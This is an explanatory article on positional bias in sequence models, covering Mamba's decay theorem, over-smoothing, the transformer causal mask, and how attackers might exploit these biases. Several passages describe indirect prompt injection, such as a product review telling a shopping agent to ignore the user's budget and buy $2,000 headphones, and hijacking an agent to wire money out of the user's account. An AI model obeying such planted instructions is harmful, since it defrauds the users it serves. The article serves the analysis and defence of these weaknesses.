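# Attacks that exploit a sequence model's positional bias

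## What positional bias is and how an attacker can use it

A sequence model is a computer program that takes an ordered series of units, called tokens, and computes an output from them, such as the next word of a text, a label for an image or a score for a search result. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of a word. In some image experiments, it is a single pixel, and the experimenters join the rows of the image end to end to form the sequence.

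Positional bias is a model's tendency to give a token more or less weight based on its position, regardless of its content. Recency bias favours the latest tokens, and primacy bias favours the earliest. Both terms come from research on human memory, where people recall the first and last items of a list better than those in between. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, compare this pattern with the behaviour of large language models, which often answer less accurately when the relevant fact is in the middle of a long document.

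Positional bias can vary very little from text to text. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports this for three fairly small language models, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Phi-2. The profiles of how much weight each model gave to each position had correlations above 0.99 across different texts. Those texts were short, and the bias may be less regular in longer ones. Still, regularity helps an attacker who can alter only part of an input. If the part that most affects the output depends on position, the attacker can find that position on one input and target it in others.

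### How the two families process a sequence

Most current language models are transformers. When a transformer processes a token, it computes a score for every token up to that point, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and adds up the tokens' stored vectors in proportion to the weights. This operation is attention. In the simple form that Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, give, the weight of token t is

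exp(hₜ·q) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ·q),

where hₜ is the vector for token t and q is a query vector against which the model compares every token. A transformer computes a new query for each token and repeats the operation in every layer. It keeps stored vectors for all earlier tokens, so the first token of a long text remains as directly available as the latest. Nothing in the formula refers to position. The bias enters by other routes, among them attention sinks, a pattern in which the first few tokens draw a large share of the weight.

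A recurrent model keeps no such archive. It carries forward a hidden state, a fixed-size memory in which it stores what it has processed, and updates that state at each token. State space models, of which Mamba is the best known, use a linear rule for the update. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, write it as

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Δₜbₜ(xₜ).

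Here xₜ is the new token, hₜ₋₁ is the old state, bₜ converts the token into a form that fits the state, and Δₜ sets how much of it goes in. The entries of Aₜ are the transition factors, one for each component of the state and usually between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 preserves the old component and a factor of 0 erases it. Mamba computes its factors from each token, whereas earlier state space models apply the same ones throughout. The state stays the same size as the input grows, so these models take little compute to run on long inputs, but new information has to share a fixed space with the old.

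Wang and colleagues liken the process to a running average. Suppose a model reads a ten-word review, counting each favourable word as +1 and every other word as −1, and its hidden state is a single number that starts at zero. At each word, the model keeps half of the old state and adds half of the new value. Each word therefore enters with a weight of 0.5, which halves with every later word. By the end, the last word has a weight of 0.5, the ninth has 0.25, and the first has 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.001. If all ten words are favourable, the final state is 0.999. Making only the first word unfavourable lowers it to 0.997. Making only the last word unfavourable lowers it to −0.001 and flips the verdict, because the other nine words have a combined weight of only 0.499. In a plain average of the ten words, either change would give 0.8.

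The readout position is the place in the sequence from which the model's answer comes. In the example, the verdict comes from the state after the tenth word. Text models often use the end of the sequence because, as *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) notes, only the last token can draw on the whole input in a model that works from left to right. If the example model instead averaged its ten successive states, the first word would weigh twice as much as the last under the same update rule, because the first word contributes to all ten states and the last word to only one.

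| Word | Keep half, use final state | Keep nine tenths, use final state | Keep half, average all ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.100 |
| 5th | 0.016 | 0.059 | 0.098 |
| 9th | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.075 |
| 10th | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.050 |

In the middle column, where the transition factor is 0.9, the last word outweighs the first by less than three to one, compared with 512 to one when the factor is 0.5. Real models have many components with different factors, stacked in many layers, so the toy example shows the direction of the effect but not its size in any actual system.

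### What the attacker can change

Region corruption means altering only a chosen stretch of the input. The stretch can be the leading tokens, the trailing tokens or something in between. The damage depends on which region the attacker can reach and how large it is. Wang and colleagues, for instance, put noise on as few as 32 of an image's 1,024 pixels.

How an attacker can use positional bias also depends on what they know. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, from black-box attackers, who have little or none and use the interfaces open to any user. Gray-box attackers fall in between: they might know the architecture but not the trained parameters. Exploiting positional bias takes little knowledge. Someone who knows only that a classifier is a state space model with its readout at the end can reasonably guess which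 part of the input to alter. Even without that knowledge, an attacker can try the same alteration at each end of the input and compare the results, provided the system returns its answers.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An attacker who wants any error can use random noise, and the natural measure is the loss of accuracy. An attacker may instead want one chosen result, such as having every image classified as "horse". The measure is then the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the chosen result. This is harder because the altered region has to outweigh the rest of the input and push the model toward one particular answer, and a region that is good for causing errors may not be good for producing a chosen result.

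Attackers often want a language model to follow their instructions instead of its user's. In prompt injection, they place those instructions in data that the model reads. NIST attributes the weakness to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. *SoK* (2026) divides the model's input into three parts: a system prompt from the developer, a message from the user, and data segments such as retrieved documents, web pages and the outputs of other programs. The model should follow the first two and treat the third only as data. In direct prompt injection, the hostile text is in the user's message, while in indirect prompt injection a third party has put it in a data segment.

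The third party's goal can also vary here. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) distinguishes hijacking, in which the model abandons its task and, for example, wires money out of the user's bank account, from outcome manipulation, which resembles changing one value in a program that otherwise runs as intended. One attack it covers is a review of $2,000 headphones containing an instruction for the model to ignore the user's budget and buy them.

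Attackers commonly have this kind of partial control. The attack settings in *Conartist* (2026) include an email that the victim's assistant later opens, a record submitted to a database, a published web page, a hotel review and a file in a shared folder. *INFUSE* (2026) adds the README file of a public software project, a comment in a code snippet and an error message from an outside service. The attacker in the *INFUSE* cases has no access to the system prompt, the user's input or the model's weights. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) describes similar limits for online shops, where an outsider can write reviews, influence rating signals and supply seller information but cannot change the user's instruction. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies indirect injection as requiring only an external attacker with black-box knowledge who can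 place content where the system will find it.

An outsider of this kind usually controls the order of words within the review or file, but much less often controls where the application places it in the model's full input. In *Conartist*, the review and file attacks both append hostile text to the end of the listing or file, though other material may still follow it before the model answers. Whether recency bias helps the attacker therefore depends partly on how the application assembles the input.

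### Architecture, training data and readout

Positional bias can follow from a model's architecture. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each earlier token affected Mamba's output and found that the effect fell steadily with distance at several model sizes, both before and throughout training. Because the pattern was present before training, the model cannot have learned it from data. Wang and colleagues also proved that influence decays exponentially with distance within a single Mamba layer.

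Training data can also produce a bias, which Yu, Han and Park (2026) tested directly in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* A dense retriever is a search model that turns queries and documents into vectors and ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. They divided Wikipedia articles into a beginning, a middle and an end, and had a language model write questions that only one part could answer. Three separate ranking models checked that each question belonged to its part. They then fine-tuned four versions of each of eight models, using about 41,000 examples per version. One version was trained on questions about beginnings only, one on middles only, one on ends only, and one on an even mixture.

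All eight models came to favour whichever position their training questions had favoured. On one benchmark, Qwen3-0.6B, a small transformer, scored 0.672 on answers near the start of a passage after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on ends. For answers far into the passage, the corresponding scores were 0.407 and 0.702. Training on an even mixture of positions cut sensitivity to position by 56–87% compared with the worst of the skewed versions. Ordinary training data are skewed towards beginnings, since news articles put the main facts first and MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search queries, concentrates its relevant passages early in documents. Yu and colleagues used synthetic questions and a controlled training recipe, so the effect may be less clear in production systems, but the experiment shows that architecture alone does not fix the direction of the bias in these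 retrievers.

The readout can also create a bias, as the last column of the table suggests. Maini and colleagues studied a recurrent network that runs over a text once forwards and once backwards and passes the final state of each run to a classifier. The forward run ends on the last words and the backward run on the first, so the middle is far from both final states. They padded film reviews with unrelated Wikipedia sentences until two thirds of the words were padding, and trained the network on 10,000 such reviews. With the padding on one side, accuracy was 85.9%, close to the 86.6% for unpadded reviews. With padding on both sides, it was 50.3%, which is what guessing would give. A version that read all the states through attention reached 86.7% on the same material. Training was part of the cause. Early on, the error signal that adjusts the network had almost vanished by the time it reached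 the middle words, so the network learned to classify from the ends.

For transformers, *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) gives upper bounds on how sensitive the output is to each token under two readout methods. Let R(j, i) add up all the routes through the layers by which token i can affect position j. If the output is read from the last position n, its sensitivity to token i is at most a constant times R(n, i). If the output is an average over all positions, its sensitivity is at most the same constant times the average of R(j, i) over every j. Actual sensitivity may be lower, but practical reports agree with these bounds. *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites studies in which text vectors taken from the last token depended heavily on the tokens just before it.

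Image models show how much this varies with architecture. Many add a class token, an extra token with no image content whose final state goes to the classifier. *Vision-LSTM* (2024) notes that vision transformers do about equally well with a class token or an average over the image, whereas Vision Mamba needs the class token in the middle of the sequence and performs much worse with other designs. *RSMamba* (2024), which describes a Mamba classifier for aerial and satellite images, reports no gain from class tokens at the start or end, a substantial gain from placing them in the middle, and the best results from averaging. By contrast, when Yu and colleagues tried four readouts on one transformer, the preferred position followed the training data with all four. Each token in that model could draw on the text on both sides, which may be why the choice of readout mattered less.

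The training task and the architecture can both contribute to positional bias. Salvatore and colleagues trained models from scratch on lists of 64 random items. When the task was to recall only the last few items, recency bias appeared, as expected. When the task was to recall the whole list in any order, transformers that work from left to right began with the earliest items, even though the task favoured no position. A recurrent network did the same, but T5, a transformer whose encoder works in both directions, did not. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) also finds both primacy and recency bias in a state space model. A system's architecture family is therefore not enough to identify its weak spot, and the system itself has to be tested.

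### Altering content and moving it

Many tests of positional bias involve no corruption. Wang and colleagues planted the same statement at different depths of a long document and asked the model to retrieve it. Yu and colleagues moved the passage that answered a query to ten different positions and kept everything else fixed. In these tests the model has the same information each time, so any difference in the result comes from the order.

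Corrupting part of an input changes the information it contains. If adding noise to the last part lowers accuracy, the model may have given that part too much weight, or the part may have contained the evidence. Corrupting an equal amount at the other end helps to separate these explanations, as does running a different model on the same altered inputs. A reordering test avoids this problem, but it shows only where a model is sensitive, not how much hostile text placed there could change the answer.

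In the toy review, reordering the words can have the same effect as changing them. Nine favourable words and one unfavourable word give 0.997 if the unfavourable one comes first and −0.001 if it comes last. A seller who decides the order of a product page could exploit this without saying anything false. A customer who can only add a review underneath has to rely on what the review says. Padding of the kind Maini and colleagues used falls between these two cases, because it keeps every original word but moves the ones that matter to positions where the model gives them little weight.

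## Why recurrent and state space models favour recent input

In the ten-word review, the first word's influence at the end depended on a single number, the share of the old state that the model kept at each word. A real state space model has thousands of these transition factors, and in Mamba they change from token to token. If they all stay well below 1, early input fades within a few dozen tokens, so an attacker should target the end of the input. If some stay very close to 1, early input can still affect the state thousands of tokens later.

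### The update rule in Mamba

With the output included, the update rule for one layer is

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Δₜbₜ(xₜ),  yₜ = cₜ(hₜ).

As before, Aₜ holds the transition factors. Δₜ is the step size, and Δₜbₜ(xₜ) is what the layer adds to the state for the new token. The state starts at zero, and the function cₜ computes the layer's output yₜ from it. S4, the family of models that preceded Mamba, learns one set of these values during training and uses it for every token.

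Mamba computes them from each token instead, a mechanism known as selection. Wang and colleagues write it as

Aₜ = exp(ΔₜA),  Δₜ = softplus(W_Δxₜ),  bₜ(xₜ) = (W_B xₜ)xₜ,  cₜ(h) = (W_C xₜ)ᵀh.

Each W is a set of learned weights, and softplus turns any number into a positive one. A holds one learned negative number for each component and stays the same throughout the text. The step size is positive, so multiplying it by a number in A gives a negative product, and the exponential of that product always lies between 0 and 1.

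A larger step size therefore makes the model erase more of the old state and write more of the new token. Mamba initialises the entries of A with negative integers, and the table gives the resulting factors for two of them.

| Step size | Factor for an entry of −1 | Factor for an entry of −16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.852 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.202 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.0000001 |

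Mamba's step size depends on a short stretch of text rather than on one token alone, because the input first passes through a short convolution that blends each token with its near neighbours (*Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba*, 2024). Mamba also represents each token as a long vector, and each number in the vector has its own channel, with a separate hidden state and step size. Some channels can therefore hold on to old material while others overwrite theirs.

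### The decay theorem

Applying the rule three times from an empty state gives

h₃ = A₃A₂Δ₁b₁(x₁) + A₃Δ₂b₂(x₂) + Δ₃b₃(x₃).

After three tokens, the state contains the first token's contribution multiplied by two transition factors, the second's by one, and the third's by none. In general, the state at position t contains what the layer wrote at position s, multiplied by every transition factor applied since.

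Wang and colleagues measure the result with the influence score, |∂yₜ/∂xₛ|, which is the size of the derivative of the output at position t with respect to the token at position s. It shows how strongly the output responds to a slight change in that token. Their theorem has three assumptions. The inputs come from a closed and bounded set, the functions that compute Aₜ, bₜ, cₜ and Δₜ are smooth, and every transition factor lies strictly between 0 and 1, with no mixing between components. Let A_max be the largest factor in any component at any token. Then

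|∂yₜ/∂xₛ| ≤ C exp(−κ(t − s)),  with κ = log(1/A_max).

This is the same as C times A_max raised to the power of the distance, where C does not depend on either position.

The proof covers the two ways a token can affect later states. The first is through its own content, which every later factor shrinks. The second exists only in models with selection, where token s also sets Aₛ, which determines how much of the earlier content survives. Changing token s therefore also changes the contributions of all earlier tokens. Those contributions pass through the same later factors, so their sum also shrinks at least as fast as A_max to the power of the distance. The first two assumptions bound the other terms in the formula. Through the second effect, a short text could also make a model lose what came before it.

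The theorem covers much of the current field. In the appendix, Wang and colleagues rewrite several other designs in the same form, including RetNet, gated linear attention, RWKV and Griffin. RetNet uses one constant factor for all components, while gated linear attention computes a factor per component from each token. The theorem does not cover plain linear attention, because its factors are exactly 1 and the tokens it adds to the state never decay.

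How much the bound restricts a model depends heavily on A_max. In a sequence of 1,024 pixels, the last 32 lie within 32 tokens of the end, and the first 32 lie at least 992 tokens from the last pixel. The middle columns show A_max raised to the powers 32 and 992.

| A_max | 32 tokens | 992 tokens | A_max / (1 − A_max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.034 | about 10⁻⁴⁵ | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.00005 | 99 |
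| 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 999 |

When A_max is 0.9, the theorem allows almost no influence from the start of the image. At 0.999, the limit on the first pixels' influence is more than a third of the limit on the last pixels' influence. A_max is the largest factor anywhere in the layer, so one slowly decaying component at one token is enough to raise it.

The constant C weakens the bound further as the decay slows, because one term in C grows in proportion to the last column of the table. With A_max at 0.999, C could be so large that the bound rules out nothing of practical interest. The theorem is most informative about layers whose factors are all clearly below 1, where one would expect recency bias anyway.

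### Older recurrent networks and the origin of the decay

The same product appears in simple recurrent networks, which predate state space models by decades. They compute hₜ = φ(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ), where W and U are learned weights and φ is a function that keeps the values within a fixed range. The derivative of a late state with respect to an early one is a product of matrices, one for each token in between. If those matrices tend to shrink vectors, the product vanishes, and if they tend to stretch them, it can explode.

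Training uses the same derivatives to adjust how the network processes its early input, so a network whose derivatives vanish cannot easily learn to use that input. Wang and colleagues trace the analysis of this problem, known as vanishing gradients, to a 1994 paper by Bengio, Simard and Frasconi. Maini and colleagues trained a recurrent network on padded film reviews, and its gradients vanished in the middle of each text.

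Long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, reduced the problem by giving the network a separate memory that changes by addition. The original version carried that memory forward with a factor of exactly 1. Later versions added a forget gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each token, so that the memory follows

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ.

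Here fₜ is the forget gate, gₜ is the new content and iₜ sets how much of it is added. The rule has the same form as Mamba's. Along the direct path through the memory, early content is again multiplied by every later forget gate, so the figures in the table above apply here too. An LSTM computes its gates partly from its previous output, whereas a Mamba layer computes them from its input alone, which lets it process many tokens in parallel.

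Researchers proposed state space models partly to avoid this decay. They built on HiPPO, a theory of how to compress a whole signal into a fixed number of coefficients. One version of HiPPO weights all of the past equally. It divides the state matrix by t at time t, so the memory changes more slowly as the signal gets longer. Wang and colleagues point out that S4 and Mamba start from the HiPPO matrix but leave out this division. Without it, the weighting of the past becomes exponential instead of uniform and favours recent input.

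Suppose a model reading the ten-word review keeps (t − 1)/t of its old state at word t and adds 1/t of the new value. The first word enters with a weight of 1, and the later factors of 1/2, 2/3 and so on up to 9/10 multiply to 1/10. The second enters with a weight of 1/2, and its later factors multiply to 1/5, so its final weight is also 1/10. All ten words end with a weight of 0.1. Because of the division by t, the model has no recency bias, even though every factor that acts on stored content is between 0 and 1, the largest is 0.9, and the theorem's bound holds.

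An upper bound on each token's influence does not determine which token has more influence. Wang and colleagues compare the product of factors to an attention weight and correctly note that the product is always larger for a nearer token, but this comparison leaves out how strongly the layer wrote each token into its state. A distant token with a large step size can outweigh a recent one with a small step size.

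Designers have good reasons to accept some decay. A factor of 1.01 would increase a token's contribution more than 19,000-fold over 992 tokens, so factors need to stay at or below 1 to keep the state stable. Wang and colleagues add that predicting the next word mostly depends on nearby text, and that decay has helped models handle inputs longer than those in training. A model can therefore score well on ordinary text prediction while retaining little from the start of a long document.

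### Measured influence and retrieval

The measurements are stronger evidence of recency bias than the theorem is. Wang and colleagues found that the logarithm of Mamba's influence scores fell almost linearly with distance, which means the scores themselves decayed roughly exponentially. They also compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, at about 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Mamba's most influential tokens were concentrated next to the output, whereas Pythia's were at both ends of the input. Over the nearest 128 tokens, the ratio of Mamba's scores to Pythia's fell roughly exponentially with distance.

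Mamba's curves were already straight before training, which could be due to the architecture, the initial values its designers chose, or both. Wang and colleagues say that the usual initialisation makes the bias worse. Other choices can have very different results. Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, trained structured state space models on a synthetic version of a psychological memory test and found that they favoured early items, contrary to the expected steady decay. According to *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, the strength of this effect depends on how the step size is initialised. However, Mamba's curves stayed straight during training, which suggests that ordinary training from the usual starting point leaves the decay in place.

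Wang and colleagues used much larger models for their retrieval test, known as a needle-in-a-haystack test. They planted false statements in long documents, such as that the capital of France is Madrid, so that they could tell whether an answer came from the text or from training. They instructed the model to rely only on the document. Mamba-Codestral-7B, a Mamba model that accepts inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, did better when the statement was near the end than when it was near the beginning. The accuracy of Mistral-7B, a transformer of similar size, stayed stable across positions.

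Recency bias would produce this behaviour, but the architecture may not be the only cause. Mamba-Codestral is a model for writing code and Mistral-7B is a general language model, so their training also differed. A wrong answer could also mean that the model retained the false statement but answered from what it had learned in training. That alone would not explain why position made a difference, but it could enlarge the difference, because a weakly retained "Madrid" has to compete with a strong association between France and Paris.

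### How far selection can slow the decay

Wang and colleagues call the bias inherent and suggest that fine-tuning a model to obey its system prompt may not remove the resulting weakness, because the bias remains whatever the weights are. They did not test this on a language model, and the theorem supports only part of the claim. The bound is exponential for any weights that satisfy the assumptions, but its rate depends on the weights and can be arbitrarily close to zero.

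Selection gives Mamba a direct way to lower the rate. Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, calculated the decay from the factors that actually occur, instead of using the largest one throughout. For a component whose entry in A is −λ, a token's influence on the state falls in proportion to

exp(−λ ΣΔ(xᵣ)),

where the sum runs over the step sizes of all later tokens. In S4 every token counts the same, so this is decay with distance. In Mamba, a token with a step size near zero adds almost nothing to the sum, and Huang and colleagues describe the effect as "freezing time". They also prove a lower bound. If λ times the total of the step sizes never exceeds some number c, however long the text becomes, an early token keeps at least a fraction e⁻ᶜ of its initial effect on that component.

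Suppose that λ is 1 and that 992 later tokens each have a step size of 0.001. Their step sizes sum to 0.992, so 37% of the early token's influence survives, as in the last row of the earlier table. If one more token has a step size of 10, the surviving share drops to about 0.002%. So selection can protect old content over a long stretch, but this depends on every token in that stretch, including any that an attacker supplies.

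A layer also needs a signal that identifies which tokens to protect. Huang and colleagues trained small models to repeat the fifth token of a random 50-token sequence, drawn from a vocabulary of 128. A model with a Mamba layer, but without the convolution and other parts that normally surround it, reached an accuracy of 0.08. When the input included each token's position, accuracy rose to 1.00, level with a transformer. S4D, a version of S4 whose factors cannot respond to the input, stayed at 0.08 even with position information. The Mamba layer could therefore retain the fifth token once something in the input identified it. In ordinary text, the words themselves may provide such signals, but the system prompt, or whichever part the attacker targets, will not necessarily contain them.

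Distance is not the only limit on memory. In associative recall, a model receives a list of keys with matching values and must later give the value for a key. Huang and colleagues prove that a single-layer Mamba model can solve a version of this task exactly, with a model size that does not depend on sequence length. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) gives a similar construction in which vocabulary size sets the required dimensions. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

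Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer Mamba model on the task and tested it on sequences of 1,024 tokens. It recalled 98.4% of values with 64 pairs, 81.8% with 128 and 36.0% with 256. Since the sequence length was fixed, at least part of the drop must come from how much the state had to hold. The kind of content also matters. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025), networks trained to reconstruct the input from Mamba's hidden states lost much more of mathematical tokens, organisation names and non-standard dialects of English than of other text.

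*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* checks whether a large trained model, Falcon Mamba 7B, contains components with factors near 1. The model had to recall items from lists of 8 to 128 short statements, such as who likes whom. Recall was best at the start and end of the list. The researchers multiplied each component's transition factors across the whole list and looked for channels in which more than 70% of the components had a product of at least 0.7. Over 100 tokens, a product of 0.7 requires an average factor of about 0.996.

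The researchers found a few such channels, concentrated in certain layers, especially layer 17. In the three layers with the most of these channels, they set the channels' factors to zero at the first statement. Recall of the first item fell sharply, whereas doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. A smaller model, Mamba 1.4B, showed a similar pattern, but the intervention had to cover more layers to have a strong effect.

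These results are good evidence that a few slow channels can preserve early input in a model whose other channels mostly favour recent input. They are consistent with the influence curves, because the average over many channels can decay steadily while a few retain a particular fact. However, the lists were short and artificial, and the needle test suggests that slow channels do not preserve early facts in very long documents.

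When the researchers placed random tokens between the list and the question, recall fell at every position, especially for the last items. An attacker who can add material between the user's text and the readout position may therefore weaken that text's influence without contradicting anything in it.

### Depth and over-smoothing

The theorem is about one layer. *On the Bottleneck of State Space Models*, an earlier paper by an overlapping group (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues), explicitly places the local bias "within a single SSM layer". Language models stack dozens of layers, and each can pass information further along.

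Suppose a layer keeps 0.9 of its old state and adds 0.1 of its new input. A token d steps back has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9ᵈ. Adding a second identical layer changes the weight to 0.01 × (d + 1) × 0.9ᵈ, because there are d + 1 ways to divide the delay between the two layers. At 32 tokens back, the second layer raises the weight from 0.0034 to 0.0113. The weight of the latest token falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the peak moves to 8 or 9 tokens back. In a chain of 48 such layers, the weighted average distance is 432 tokens, compared with 9 for one layer. The weight still decays exponentially at very long distances, but depth greatly extends the range over which the decay is mild. Real models also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so the latest tokens can still reach the final output directly.

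Wang and colleagues accept that depth helps, and they tested its limits by training Mamba models of 140 to 550 million parameters, with 16 to 72 layers, on texts of 2,048 or 8,192 tokens. With the longer texts, deeper models beat shallower ones of the same size, but the gains levelled off at around 32 to 48 layers, and models with 64 or 72 layers did worse. With the shorter texts, models with more than 48 layers did worse than those with 16.

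Their explanation is over-smoothing, in which the representations of different tokens become more and more alike from layer to layer until the model can hardly tell them apart. A state that works as a running average blends each token with those before it, and dozens of rounds of blending wash out the differences. They prove that, under conditions that keep the update stable, the largest difference between any two hidden states is at most

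1 − A_min^(T−1)

times the largest difference between the encoded tokens, where A_min is the smallest transition factor and T is the length of the sequence.

Like the decay theorem, this result is weak over much of its range. With 1,024 tokens and an A_min of 0.9, the multiplier differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁴⁷, so the theorem guarantees no noticeable smoothing. With an A_min of 0.999, the multiplier is 0.64, which is a considerable loss of difference between tokens in every layer, but even the fastest-fading component must then fade very slowly. The measurements are again stronger evidence. In a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters, the differences between token representations shrank faster with depth than in a transformer of the same size.

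Later work partly supports this account. *Mitigating Over-Smoothing in Mamba2 via Spectral Domain Analysis* finds that Mamba-2 acts as a low-pass filter, removing rapid changes from one token to the next, which leads to over-smoothing. *Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models* finds that, in models trained on a real-world task, a layer could act as a low-pass, band-pass or high-pass filter depending on the architecture. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since Wang and colleagues call any filter low-pass if its response tends to zero at ever higher frequencies, which includes filters that pass only a middle band. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) gives a condition under which suitably scaled skip connections are guaranteed to prevent rank collapse, a closely related loss of variety among token representations. Over-smoothing is thus a real drawback of depth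 in the models tested, but Wang and colleagues' abstract calls it "inevitable", which seems too strong for complete architectures.

Small transition factors keep tokens distinct but shorten the memory, while large ones lengthen the memory but make tokens less distinct. A layer can mathematically have some of each, and Wang and colleagues say that selection could in principle achieve this. In practice, they found that over 60% of channels had a spread of less than 0.5 between their largest and smallest factors. Das and Zhu, in *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*, restate this as a collapse of the learned factors into a narrow range. If that is right, much of the recency bias in current models comes from how training sets the factors, and a remedy such as polarization, which fixes one factor at 1 and another at 0, could reduce it.

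### Inputs longer than the training texts

A model's recency bias can reverse when a text is much longer than those it was trained on. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, gave models a long text, deleted its opening, and measured how much the predicted probabilities for the next token changed. They call this measure effective remembrance. It is half the sum of the absolute changes, and ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). In a model with strong recency bias, removing the first few tokens of a very long text should make almost no difference.

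The texts were four times as long as those used in training, or 8,192 tokens for the Mamba models. Removing the opening tokens greatly changed the prediction of a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters. The original Mamba and gated linear attention also depended too heavily on distant tokens. These results are compatible with the influence curves, because the influence score measures the effect of slightly changing one token, while effective remembrance measures the effect of removing a whole stretch. But they show that steady decay describes these models poorly outside their training lengths.

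Buitrago Ruiz and Gu argue that the models had overfitted to hidden states from early in a text. Every training text began from a state of zero and stopped after a fixed number of tokens, so the models never encountered the states that build up later. In a small Mamba-2 model, the spread of values in the hidden state was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048, where its training texts ended. One model of 85 million parameters handled longer texts well early in training and lost this ability only after training on at least 7.5 times the amount of data usually recommended for its size.

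An experiment in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* also suggests that the zero starting state contributes to positional bias. Filling the state of one layer in Falcon Mamba with random numbers at the start of a list improved recall of the middle items and made recall more even across positions, even though these lists were short.

An attacker who has tested a model on short inputs could therefore target the wrong end of a long one. Removing the effect also takes little training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training the models, starting from hidden states left over from other texts. For Mamba-2, 500 steps of this training, about 0.1% of the original amount, ended the excessive dependence on the opening tokens, and models trained on texts of 2,000 tokens could then handle 128,000.

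## Why transformers favour the start and the end of the input

A transformer stores a vector for every token, so early text does not fade as it does in a hidden state. The transformer's positional bias has other causes, some favouring the start of the input and others the end. Their balance varies between models, so a transformer's weak region is harder to predict than Mamba's.

### The causal mask

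Most language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so a causal mask keeps them from using later tokens during training. The mask lets each token attend, or give weight, only to itself and earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the result as a directed graph with a clear positional bias. The first token is available to every token in the sequence, and each later one is available to fewer, until the last is available only to itself.

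Suppose an input has four tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it may use. In one layer, the final token gives all four a weight of 0.25, so there is no bias yet. The bias appears in the second layer, because the vectors that the final token averages there are already blends. Token one's vector still contains only token one. Token two's is half token one and half token two, token three's is an even blend of the first three tokens, and token four's is an even blend of all four. The total weight of token one is therefore

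(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.52.

Token two is missing from the first blend, so its weight is (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.27. Token three gets 0.15 and token four gets 0.06. Token one reaches the output through all four blends, while token four reaches it through only one. With a third layer, token one's weight rises to 0.72.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result for networks that consist only of attention layers with bounded weights. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share of the output approaches 1 and every other token's share shrinks exponentially. This happens even when attention is uneven, because softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, always gives every permitted token a weight above zero. Limiting each token's attention to a short window of earlier tokens slows the drift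 towards the start but does not stop it.

For long texts with even attention, Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a formula for the weight at relative position x after H layers, where x runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

A value of 1 means an even share. With a single layer, the formula gives 1 everywhere. With two layers, it gives 4.6 at 1% of the way through the text, 0.69 halfway through and 0.11 at 90%.

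### Residual connections

If the causal mask were the only influence, a deep transformer's output would depend almost entirely on its first token. Real transformers also have residual (skip) connections, which carry each token's content up through the layers without averaging it with anything else. The answer usually comes from the final position, so these connections mainly increase the final token's influence.

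The table shows how this changes the example if each layer keeps half of a token's old vector and takes the other half from attention.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Three layers, attention only | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Two layers, half kept | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Three layers, half kept | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

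The weights now form a U, with the lowest value at token three. The last two rows also show that extra depth still moves weight back towards the start. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) proves that the first token's weight eventually dominates as layers are added if attention's share stays the same in every layer. Under the paper's assumptions, a model with unlimited depth avoids this only if attention's share shrinks fast enough from layer to layer that the shares have a finite sum. Real models have only a few dozen layers, so both ends can keep a high weight.

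### Position encodings

The mask and the residual connections do not depend on how far apart two tokens are. Most transformers also have a position encoding, which gives the model information about each token's position. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. RoPE, which is more common in current models, rotates each token's query and key vectors by angles proportional to its position, so the attention score depends partly on distance.

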